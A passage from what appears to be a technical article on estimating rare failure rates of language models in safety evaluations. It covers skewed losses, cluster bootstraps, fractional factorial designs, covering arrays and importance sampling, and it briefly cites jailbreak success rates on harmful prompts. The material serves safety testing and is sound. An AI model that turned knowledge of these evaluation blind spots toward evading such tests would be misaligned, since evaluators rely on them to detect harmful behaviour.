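A finite average may also be impossible to estimate. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) shows that an event with probability $\tau$ and a loss of $v/\tau$ adds $v$ to the average loss, however small $\tau$ is, and that a sample that misses the event contains no information about $v$. More generally, if losses have no upper limit, no method can guarantee a finite confidence interval for their mean without further assumptions. This is the Bahadur–Savage theorem, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Assuming a maximum loss restores the guarantee, but the interval may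 be too wide to be useful. With a maximum of $1 billion per failure, 50,000 runs without a failure show only that the average loss is below $60,000 per run. Reporting a separate failure rate for each level of severity is more informative.

Importance weights do have an average, which is always 1 when the proposal can produce every output that the tested model can. Their variance may be infinite. Suppose the tested model ends its output after each token with probability 1/2, and the proposal does so with probability 7/8. An output of $x$ tokens has probability $2^{-x}$ under the model and $7\times 8^{-x}$ under the proposal, so its weight is $4^x/7$. The average squared weight is

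$$\sum_{x=1}^{\infty} 7\cdot 8^{-x}\left(\frac{4^x}{7}\right)^2=\sum_{x=1}^{\infty}\frac{2^x}{7},$$

which is infinite. Long outputs are rare under the proposal, but their weights grow faster than their probability shrinks.

The variance computed from a sample of weights is always finite, so infinite variance is easy to miss. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) shows the observed variance growing as the sample gets larger. Limiting output length doesn't necessarily help. If both models must stop at 20 tokens, the variance in this example falls to about 670,000, but most of it comes from 20-token outputs, which the proposal produces about once in $10^{17}$ tries. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that, at realistic sample sizes, weights with finite variance can behave just like weights with infinite variance.

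Condition rates have neither defect. They lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and the standard error of plain Monte Carlo with single runs is the same however the failures are distributed. The difficulty is skewness, a measure of lopsidedness equal to the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) calculates that an ordinary 95% interval needs about 5,000 observations from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%. The required number grows with the square of the skewness. A single run in the constructed grid has a skewness of about 95, so the same accuracy would take around 11 million runs, more than 200 times the budget. *Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded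 Random Variable* (Chen, 2008) also warns that the error can be intolerable for bounded but highly skewed quantities, even with a very large sample.

The AI literature also uses "heavy-tailed" for the opposite end of the distribution, where rates pile up near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way for jailbreak success rates, and reports the pattern in most of the models it examined on 159 harmful prompts. A few prompts had such low success rates that they withstood very many attempts. Tiny rates hardly affect the average. In the constructed grid, the conditions that fail once in a million runs contribute 0.9% of the grid-average rate, but if every condition were run 10,000 times, they would make up about half of the conditions that failed at least once.

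### An upper bound that is too low a third of the time

Clopper-Pearson intervals remain valid when failure rates are skewed across conditions, but only if the runs are independent draws from the grid. With such skew, that assumption matters a great deal.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 conditions at random, runs each 50 times, and treats the 50,000 runs as independent. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate per 100,000 runs is 6 with no failures, 9.5 with one and 12.6 with two. The true average rate across the grid is 11 per 100,000, so the bound is too low whenever the evaluator sees fewer than two failures.

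If the 50,000 runs were independent, the evaluator would see fewer than two failures 2.7% of the time. But as noted earlier, 37% of samples of 1,000 conditions contain none of the 240 worst. Those samples produce half a failure on average, and 91% of them show fewer than two, which makes up 33% of all samples. Samples that contain a bad condition but happen to show few failures bring the total to 34%. The supposed 95% bound therefore covers the true rate only 66% of the time.

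| Conditions drawn | Runs in each | Chance of drawing none of the 240 worst | How often the bound is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | practically zero | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 37% | 34% |
| 100 | 500 | 90% | 80% |

Running each of 50,000 conditions once corrects the bound, because the sample contains about 50 of the worst conditions and about five of those will fail.

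With five runs per condition, the bound is also too low less than 5% of the time in this grid, but only because the grid has enough of the worst conditions. If 24 conditions that always fail replaced the 240 that fail one time in ten, the grid-average rate would be the same, but with 10,000 conditions run five times each, the bound would be too low about a third of the time. With single runs, it would still be too low 2.7% of the time, because the Clopper-Pearson guarantee for independent draws doesn't depend on how the failures are spread.

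The same choice affects ordinary benchmarks, though less. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When each question was repeated three times, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets. A plan that added questions first, and then new prompt wordings, kept coverage at 97% or more.

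### Resampling whole conditions

The cluster bootstrap is a standard remedy for grouped data. From the 1,000 tested conditions, the evaluator draws 1,000 with replacement, keeps the 50 runs of each together, and calculates the share of runs that failed. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of these shares as the upper bound. This bound accounts for runs within a condition being similar, as long as the sample contains the conditions that matter.

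If the sample contains no bad condition, no resample can contain one either. If none of the 50,000 runs failed, every resample has zero failures and the upper bound is zero. On the constructed grid, the cluster bootstrap's upper bound is too low 37% of the time, slightly worse than the 34% from ignoring the grouping. Hesterberg explains that when a sample misses the long tail, both the mean and the standard error are too small, so the interval is too narrow in the cases where it should be wide.

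Clustered standard errors, a formula-based alternative, are also zero when no run fails. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them contained the true rate less often than stated on small simulated benchmarks with grouped questions. Qiu tested the bootstrap on real results from coding agents. When 40 tasks came from two software projects, resampling whole projects gave 95% intervals with only 53% coverage. When all 40 came from one project, coverage was zero because every resample was identical, while intervals that ignored the grouping still had 83% coverage.

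Qiu's remedy is to estimate the design effect from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same tasks, and to widen the ordinary interval by a factor of its square root. This restored coverage to 94–95% on the coding tasks. In the constructed grid the design effect is about 5.5, so the 50,000 runs give about as much information as 9,200 independent ones. If none of the runs failed, the upper bound would then be 33 in 100,000, safely above the true rate. But the evaluator can't get 5.5 from a sample that contains no bad conditions, because such a sample would suggest a design effect of about 1.04. The outside data must already contain the bad conditions, and an earlier model may have failed under different ones.

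Without such data, the evaluator can count conditions instead of runs. The share of failures in a condition can't vary more than a single yes-or-no result with the same mean, so 1,000 conditions are worth at least 1,000 independent runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) bases its intervals on 52 prompts instead of 670 outputs where the judgements on individual outputs were no longer available. A narrower option is the Gaffke interval, which works for independent values between 0 and 1. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that, in large samples, it is about as narrow as an interval with guaranteed coverage can be.

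If none of the 1,000 conditions shows a failure, the Gaffke upper bound is 0.3%, the same as the rule of three gives for 1,000 runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes a bootstrap that adds an invented success and an invented failure to the data before resampling. Applying this idea to the grid would mean adding one condition that always fails and one that never fails, which also gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

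That bound is 27 times the true rate, and 50 times the bound from running 50,000 conditions once each with no failures. More repeats can't lower it, because if 0.3% of the grid's conditions failed every time, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, however many times each was run.

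## Can a structured fraction of the grid stand in for the whole?

A random sample leaves to chance which languages, system prompts and tools appear together. A fractional factorial design instead picks the combinations by rule, so that a small part of the grid covers every factor evenly. Experimenters in agriculture and industry have long used such designs. They work well when each factor has much the same effect regardless of the other settings, but badly when a failure requires one exact combination.

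### Five factors in 16 conditions

Suppose an evaluator varies five factors with two levels each: language, system prompt, role-play, web search and conversation length. The full grid has $2^5=32$ conditions. If the factors are labelled A to E and their levels are coded as −1 and +1, the evaluator can pick 16 conditions by writing out every combination of A, B, C and D and setting E to the product of the other four. Pashley and Bind (2019) describe this construction in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*.

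The main effect of a factor is the average failure rate at its +1 level minus the average at its −1 level. An interaction measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the levels of others. To estimate it, the evaluator multiplies the levels of the factors involved in each condition, then compares the average failure rate where the product is +1 with the average where it is −1.

The 32 condition rates determine 32 quantities: the average, five main effects and 26 interactions. Sixteen conditions can't separate them all. Because E always equals ABCD, the product BCDE always equals A, so the comparison meant to give the main effect of A gives the sum of A and BCDE. Statisticians call two such effects aliased. Every quantity has one partner:

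| What the evaluator wants | What is mixed in with it |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate | Half the five-way interaction |
| Each of 5 main effects | The four-way interaction of the other factors |
| Each of 10 pairwise interactions | The three-way interaction of the other factors |

These 16 conditions are also an orthogonal array of strength four, which Lin and Stufken (2025) define in *Orthogonal Arrays* as an array where any four factors show each combination of their levels equally often. The resolution of such a design is its strength plus one, so this design has resolution V, meaning that main effects and pairwise interactions are not mixed with one another. Weaker arrays need fewer conditions. Lin and Stufken give one that fits 11 two-level factors into 12 conditions, but it partly mixes each main effect with pairwise interactions of other factors.

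If failures depend on no more than four of the five factors, the average over the 16 conditions equals the average over all 32, apart from sampling noise. For example, a failure that needs both Swahili and web search can occur in 8 of the 32 conditions and 4 of the 16, a quarter of each.

### The design in use

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this design to test which published improvements still help when combined in a small language model. The five switches were mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks), an optimiser called Muon, a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a recurrent method, extra normalisation, and a gate on the attention output. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two random seeds, and measured the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token.

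Experts lowered the loss by 0.098 on average, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019, while the gate made almost no difference. Each of these estimates differed by no more than 0.004 between the two seeds. The largest pairwise contrast, 0.012, could be the interaction between Muon and the hybrid or the three-way interaction of the other three switches. The design cannot distinguish the two, and the second seed doesn't help because it repeats the same 16 combinations. Sengupta also notes that a contrast could be near zero because two large effects with opposite signs cancel out.

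Every combination in the selection had an odd number of switches on, which excluded the ordinary model, where every switch is off. The gate's average effect in the selection was close to zero, but in a separate comparison, adding the gate alone to the ordinary model lowered the loss by 0.019. Similarly, if a safety evaluator tests a half of the grid that leaves out the default configuration most users get, a factor's average effect in that half could differ from its effect on the default.

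Prompts are often also limited to a few instructions, because too many confuse the model. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) constructs designs in which every prompt contains the same number of components. It uses 15 instructions, such as "Think through this step by step", and allows exactly three per prompt, which gives 455 possible prompts. Each design tested 21 of these prompts by having Llama 3.1 8B answer the same 200 school maths problems with each one.

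The analysis assumed that the effects of the instructions add up. There was little alternative, because 21 prompts of three instructions each can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. In the estimates from all three designs that the researchers had tuned on a pilot, telling the model to set up equations or to draw a table lowered its accuracy. For eight of the nine designs compared, a prompt combining the three instructions that the design ranked worst scored 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points lower on fresh problems than a prompt with no instructions.

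Finding helpful instructions was harder. The top three from the best design raised accuracy by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A random choice of 21 prompts did about as well as the tuned designs on this check, with a gain of 1.1 points, but Xie and colleagues attribute this to luck because the precision of its estimates varied much more. The model in this experiment got about 83% of the problems right, but at the failure rate of the constructed grid, the 4,200 outputs behind one of these designs would most likely contain no failures.

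### A failure that needs one exact combination

These designs assume that high-order interactions are negligible. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) describes the art of the method as aliasing effects thought to be important with effects thought to be negligible. A failure confined to one combination of conditions is close to the worst possible violation of that assumption.

Suppose one of the 32 conditions always fails and the others never do. The true average failure rate is 1/32. Each effect is the average failure rate of 16 conditions minus that of the other 16. The failing condition is in one of these groups, so all 31 effects are plus or minus 1/16, and the five-way interaction is as large as any main effect.

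Half of the time, the 16 chosen conditions do not include the bad one. The evaluator then sees no failures, and all the estimates are zero because the aliased effects cancel. Otherwise, the aliased effects add up. The estimated average is 1/16, twice the truth, and each of the other 15 estimates is plus or minus 1/8. Someone reading only these estimates would conclude that all five factors and all ten pairs matter equally, when the failure needs all five settings at once. The raw list of results would be more useful, since it shows a single failure and the condition that produced it.

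Chen (2026) proves in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* that, when a fixed number of subjects is randomly assigned to conditions, putting more subjects in each of fewer conditions does not by itself reduce the variance. Running 16 conditions four times therefore isn't more precise just because of the extra repetition than running 32 conditions twice, which takes the same 64 runs and avoids aliasing.

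### How large are real interactions?

Measuring this requires a complete grid. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used one with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics. In each of the 2,464 combinations, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A small classifier then scored each neutral passage on a scale between the model's own passages for and against the position. About 88% of the variance in these scores was among passages from the same combination. The remaining 12% divides as follows.

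| Source | Share of total variance | Share of the remaining 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Model, language and topic separately | 4.2% | 35% |
| Pairwise interactions | 6.7% | 56% |
| Three-way interaction | 1.1% | 9% |

Nearly all of the pairwise variation comes from the interaction between language and topic. Language alone explains only 1.0% of the total, so no language shifts the results in the same direction across all topics. A design that estimated only main effects would therefore miss most of the pattern, while a resolution V design, which also estimates pairwise interactions, would capture about nine-tenths of it.

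There is reason not to rely on it too heavily. The ten neutral passages were worded differently, and the variance within combinations was almost the same at temperature zero (86.8% against 87.3%, on five models), so much of what looks like noise here is sensitivity to wording. A finer grid would include wording as a factor, and wording could interact strongly with the other factors.

The result also concerns the average slant of ordinary text, and rare behaviour in the same experiment looked different. The choice of model explained 0.04% of the variance in slant, but Amayuelas and colleagues found that three of the 11 models produced 84% of the 790 refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused 5.5% of requests, and two models refused none. The researchers did not compute the variance table for refusals, and a failure in a single combination would barely affect such a table.

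### Covering every pair or triple once

Software testers have a less demanding goal: every combination of settings for any $t$ factors must occur in at least one test, but not equally often. A set of tests that meets this goal is called a $t$-way covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Of the possible combinations of all four factors, 34 are permitted, and nine tests are enough to cover every permitted pair of settings.

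The array needs at least as many tests as the product of the $t$ largest numbers of levels. For the constructed grid, the minimum is 120 × 10 = 1,200 conditions to cover all pairs and 120 × 10 × 8 = 9,600 to cover all triples. Covering all four-way combinations takes 48,000, which just fits the budget. One way to do this is to number the levels of each factor from zero, run every combination of request, system prompt, language and framing, and use the tool set-up whose number is the remainder when the sum of those four numbers is divided by 5.

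The case for covering arrays comes from studies of conventional software. Qin and colleagues report that in those studies, two-way testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%. *ASTRAL* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with test prompts that combine safety categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques. But a software fault usually appears every time its trigger does, whereas a language model may fail only one time in ten under the same conditions.

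If a particular request under a particular system prompt fails 10% of the time, regardless of the other settings, one pass through a 1,200-condition array has a 10% chance of revealing the failure, because the array includes that pair exactly once. Raising the chance to 95% takes 29 passes, or 34,800 runs. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3.6 million runs. If the failure requires a specific combination of all five settings, the array probably doesn't include it, because 1,200 conditions are only 0.5% of the grid.

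A covering array also doesn't give a failure rate. A single run can't measure the rate for a pair of settings, and the share of all tests that fail can't measure the overall rate, because the array may over-represent some combinations. In the nine-test example, three tests (33%) combine a virtual private network with an Oracle database, but only 26% of the permitted combinations do.

Deterministic outputs would remove the first difficulty, and Wan and Wang (2026) show in *M$^3$-Test* how much difficulty remains. Using greedy decoding, they tested four small open models on questions about images, with all 400 combinations of image and question distortions for each question. Then they took the questions that a model answered correctly under each distortion alone but got wrong under some combination, and checked how many of these a smaller test would have caught.

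Covering arrays of 25 combinations, which included every pair of settings, caught 51% to 57% of the affected questions on average. Random choices of 25 caught 40% to 46%, and starting with the strongest distortions caught 61% to 68%. Covering pairs therefore worked better than random choice but still missed almost half of the affected questions. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occur at particular combinations of all four factors (the type and strength of each distortion). Part of that pattern may be an artefact, since they generated each strength level separately and a failure could depend on which letters a particular typo changed.

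### Choosing the fraction at random

An evaluator who can't rule out high-order interactions can still keep the estimated average unbiased by choosing the fraction at random. Chen proves that when each possible fraction is equally likely, aliased effects don't bias the estimate of a main effect or interaction. Instead, the squares of the aliased effects add to the estimate's variance.

The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of results within conditions, so it leaves out that extra variance. In the grid of 32 with one condition that always fails, a randomly chosen half gives an average failure rate of either 0 or 1/16. The mean of these two values is 1/32, the true rate, so the estimate is unbiased. But results don't vary within any condition, so the interval has zero width and misses the true rate every time.

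The same thing can happen in the constructed grid. The grid divides into five fractions of 48,000 conditions, and adding a random number from 0 to 4 before taking the remainder selects one of them. If the 240 worst conditions are all 120 requests under one language, one system prompt, one tool set-up and two framings, every fraction contains exactly 48 of them. But if all 240 are in the same fraction, the evaluator has an 80% chance of testing none. Assuming the other conditions are spread evenly, a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound that treats the 48,000 runs as independent is then too low 73% of the time.

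A small change fixes this. The evaluator keeps the 48,000 combinations of request, system prompt, language and framing, but draws a tool set-up at random for each one separately. Let $q_i$ be the average failure rate of the five conditions in group $i$. The draws are independent, so the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)\le(1-\bar p)^n,$$

because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. A clean result is therefore no more likely than under plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs, and the rule of three still holds. The Clopper-Pearson limits remain valid too, by a theorem that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956. Neither argument assumes anything about interactions. Even when all 240 bad conditions lie in one of the five rule-based fractions, the upper bound is now too low only about 3% of the time.

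The structure adds little precision in the constructed grid. Lin and Stufken report that sampling based on strength-two arrays removes main effects and pairwise interactions from the variance of an average. In this grid, however, removing every difference between conditions would lower the relative standard error only from 43% to 41%.

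## How does importance sampling measure a rare failure within one condition?

Most of the error comes from the randomness of the outputs within each condition, so choosing conditions better removes little of it. To reduce the error within conditions, an evaluator has to change how the outputs are sampled. Importance sampling draws them from a substitute model, called the proposal, which fails far more often than the tested model, and then weights each output to correct for the substitution. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that the technique can turn a problem "from intractable to easy" but can also give infinite variance.

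Importance sampling works on one condition at a time. With 500 samples per condition, the constructed grid's budget of 50,000 runs would cover only 100 of its 240,000 conditions, so the method suits a condition that the evaluator already has a reason to examine.

### The reweighting identity

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the tested model produces output $y$ in the condition, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal does. Let $F(y)$ be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The condition rate is the total probability of all failing outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(y)$ gives

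$$p_c=\sum_y P(y)F(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,F(y).$$

The ratio $w(y)=P(y)/Q(y)$ is the importance weight. The right-hand side is the average of $w(y)F(y)$ over outputs from the proposal, so the evaluator can draw $n$ outputs from the proposal and calculate

$$\hat p_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(y_i)F(y_i).$$

A failing output that is a thousand times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failing output that the tested model can. Computing these weights requires both models' token probabilities, so an outside evaluator who sees only a model's text cannot use the method.

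Dividing the estimate by the sample's average weight, to correct for that average rarely being exactly 1, can make the estimate much less accurate when the probability is small. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, estimated a 1% tail of a normal distribution from 40 samples. Without the division, the mean squared error was about 36 times smaller than with ordinary sampling. With the division, it was about two-thirds larger than with ordinary sampling. The division adds noise because the average includes the weights of harmless outputs, which contribute nothing to the undivided estimate.

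### How often the proposal fails, and how evenly

A proposal that often produces failures can still give poor estimates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by splitting the variance into two terms.

Let $f$ be the proposal's failure rate. For each failing output, let $R(y)$ be its share of all failures under the tested model divided by its share under the proposal. The output's weight is then $(p_c/f)\,R(y)$. Over the proposal's failures, $R$ has an average of 1 and a variance $D$, which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence. The average of $(wF)^2$ is therefore $p_c^2(1+D)/f$, and subtracting the squared mean gives

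$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_c)=\frac{p_c^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-f}{f}+\frac{D}{f}\right].$$

The first term is large when the proposal seldom fails, and the second is large when the proposal produces some kinds of failure too often and others too rarely. In plain Monte Carlo, the proposal is the tested model, so $f=p_c$ and $D=0$, and the formula reduces to the one used earlier.

If a condition in the constructed grid fails once in a million runs, measuring its rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs. With a proposal that fails half the time and reproduces the ways of failing in exactly the right proportions, it takes 100 runs. If the proportions are off by enough to make $D=9$, it takes 1,900.

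Once half of the proposal's samples are failures, the first term is 1, and making failures more common can't reduce it much further. The second term has no upper limit. An ideal proposal would produce only failures, each with probability $P(y)/p_c$, and its estimate would have no variance. But constructing it requires knowing $p_c$, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

### Why long outputs make the weights unstable

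Since an output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the weight is a product too. For an output of $L$ tokens,

$$w(y)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{P(y_\ell\mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})}{Q(y_\ell\mid y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})}.$$

Small differences between the tested model and the proposal at each token multiply into large differences over a long response. Suppose every token is a choice between two words, and the tested model picks each with probability 0.5 while the proposal picks the first with probability 0.6. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of about 1.04 per token, reaching 1.5 after 10 tokens, 7.7 after 50 and about 3,500 after 200.

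The average weight remains 1, but after 200 tokens the median is 0.018. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of many small terms and roughly follows a bell curve, so the weight has a long upper tail. More than half of the average comes from about one sample in 400. A small set of samples usually contains none of these, so its estimate is usually too low, and the occasional set that does contain one gives an estimate that is far too high.

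The prompt adds no factors to the product, however long it is, because both models receive it unchanged. But each generated token adds one, and an agent's trajectory may contain thousands. The product would stay stable over that length only if the proposal differed from the tested model at very few of those tokens.

### A way of failing that the proposal almost never produces

Suppose the tested model can fail in two ways under one condition, with probabilities of 3 and 7 in 100,000, so the true failure rate is 10 in 100,000. The proposal produces the first type of failure with probability 0.5 and the second with probability one in a million. For simplicity, all outputs within each type have the same weight.

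| | First way of failing | Second way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the tested model | 3 in 100,000 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Importance weight | 0.00006 | 70 |
| Expected number in 500 samples | 250 | 0.0005 |

In 99.95% of repetitions with 500 samples each, the evaluator sees about 250 failures, all of the first kind. The estimate is then close to 3 in 100,000, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 2.7 to 3.3 in 100,000, while the true rate is three times the upper end. In the other 0.05% of repetitions, one failure of the second kind appears and the estimate jumps to about 14%, or 1,400 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased only because of these rare jumps. Its true variance is 49 times that of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs.

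The usual warning sign for unstable weights is a low effective sample size, which for a set of observed weights is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. Here all 250 observed failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 250, the highest possible value. With unlimited samples, the same calculation would give about one effective failure for every 245,000 observed.

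Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to tune their proposal, but caution that it does not account for failures missing from the sample. Drawing more samples from the same proposal is a slow remedy, since it would take about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing the second way of failing, compared with about 43,000 runs of the tested model itself. Evaluators can also check the proposal by computing the weight of any failure found in ordinary runs. A weight of 70 would immediately show that the proposal undersamples that failure.

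### Rates near 1 in 10,000

Angell and colleagues, whose repeated-sampling experiment showed how many queries fail only after thousands of outputs, used importance sampling to avoid generating most of those outputs. Their proposal was the less safe version of the tested model mentioned earlier. They adjusted how much it differed from the original and how many tokens it generated before the original took over. After the switch, tokens are drawn with the original model's probabilities, so the weight stops changing. They chose these settings using a tenth of the queries, then used one proposal per tested model for all the queries.

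They compared importance sampling estimates from up to 1,000 samples with ordinary failure counts from 10,000 runs per query. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

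The comparison is a weaker test at low rates. A reference rate of 1 in 10,000 rests on a single failure in 10,000 runs, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 56 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues also left out queries with no failures in the reference runs. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has roughly a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 runs. If it does, its reference rate is at least ten times too high, and a perfect estimate would look like a large underestimate. Their experiment therefore supports the method at rates that 10,000 runs can measure, but provides little evidence about the much smaller estimates it also produced.

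In their published comparison, Angell and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from its reference, but not how often an interval around the estimate would contain the true rate.

### Rates down to 1 in a billion

To get reference rates, Yang and colleagues chose events whose rates they could calculate accurately. In most of their tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in a short continuation of a story prompt. For each ordinary run, they added up the probabilities the model gave that token at each step until it first appeared. On average, this sum equals the event's rate exactly, and every run contributes to the average, even if the token never appears. About a million runs gave the rates of the rarest events, near 1 in a billion, with a relative standard error of about 1%.

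Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a separate proposal for each event. Training raises a smooth score that tends to be high when the event occurs, while a penalty keeps the proposal's token probabilities close to the tested model's. The penalty becomes stronger when the effective sample size is below a target and weaker when it is above. Coverage depends more on the score than on the penalty, because if the score favours only some of the ways an event can happen, the penalty won't bring back the others.

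The tests covered 319 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. For events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, importance sampling typically needed about 1,100 samples from the proposal, compared with about 92 million ordinary runs. Including the time for training the proposal, the average reduction in computing time for GPT-2 events in this range was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy they reported.

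The saving depends strongly on how rare the event is, because training takes about the same amount of work for common and rare events. The table shows events in which three given words must appear in order within ten tokens.

| True rate | Ordinary runs needed | Samples from the proposal needed | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold (a loss) |
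| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42-fold (a loss) |
| 5.8 in 1,000,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| 1.3 in 1,000,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

Ordinary sampling needs about 3 divided by the event's rate in runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Events that required three words in any order were harder, and importance sampling reduced the runs needed for them by at most a factor of 11. The proposal distribution has to cover every order, and uneven coverage makes the importance weights vary more. Gemma-2, the larger model, needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for single-token events of similar rarity.

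If training took the same amount of compute for the constructed grid, then at this accuracy it would use more compute than it saved for conditions that fail one time in ten or one time in a thousand. It would save compute overall for conditions that fail once in a million, but these hardly affect the grid-average rate. Importance sampling is therefore most useful to someone who plans to use one apparently safe condition many millions of times.

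Yang and colleagues report the error, measured in powers of ten, that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. With 128 samples per estimate, this error was typically a factor of about 15 for GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million. They chose this measure over relative squared error, under which an underestimate scores at most 1, however far it falls below the true rate. One event with a rate near 1 in 10 billion had the most scattered estimates, and most were too low. By relative squared error, that event still showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling.

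This comes closer to a coverage test than the comparison by Angell and colleagues, because it compares many repeated estimates with a trustworthy rate. But it measures the spread of the estimates and provides no intervals whose coverage could be checked. An evaluator could create an interval around each estimate by dividing and multiplying it by 15. That interval would be reliable for a new failure only if the proposal covers the failure's different forms as well as it covered those of the test events. A harmful answer can take many more forms than the appearance of a token.

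A proposal is also specific to the failure it was built for. When Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained for one token on events that could also occur through other tokens, the error grew. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to sample only from the tested model, and its method does this in stages.

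### Reweighting compared with extrapolation

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also found missing forms of failure outside constructed examples, in programming tasks where the failure is insecure code. They take a model before and after training that made the failure rarer, and define a continuous family of models that includes both versions and extends to ones that fail often. They then draw about 1,000 outputs from one model in this family that fails often and use them for two estimates.

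One is the importance sampling estimate. The other extends a straight line from the common failures back to the rare ones. If $G(t)$ is the failure rate at setting $t$ and $P_t(y)$ the probability of output $y$ there, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log G(t)=\operatorname{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log P_t(y)\;\Big|\;y\text{ is a failure}\right].$$

The slope of the log failure rate is an average over failures, so a single batch at one setting gives both the failure rate there and the direction in which it is changing. Extrapolating linearly from that setting to the model of interest assumes that the slope stays constant.

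Of 41 rates estimated this way, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of runs. Twenty-nine of the 41 rates came from 14 test cases that called for a single short expression, where the failure has essentially one form. For these, reweighting the same outputs was as accurate as extrapolation, with a median error of a factor of 1.35. Results were more mixed for the other 12 rates, which involved whole functions. The table shows five of those 12, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means agreement.

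| Directly counted rate | Share of those failures whose form also appeared in the batch | Extrapolation ÷ count | Reweighting ÷ count | 95% interval for reweighting ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.008 to 0.020 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.19 to 52 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.091 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.58 to 1.91 |
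| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 0.85 to 2.11 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate is about one-eightieth of the counted rate, and its narrow interval excludes the counted rate, much as in the example with two ways of failing. Reichherzer and colleagues obtained these intervals by resampling and point out that the intervals cannot account for forms of failure absent from the batch. In the second and third rows, every directly counted failure came from programs that opened a file safely but did not catch one kind of error. These programs failed the benchmark's security test without showing the weakness it was meant to detect. A family of models that produces insecure file handling more often does not necessarily make this mistake more often.

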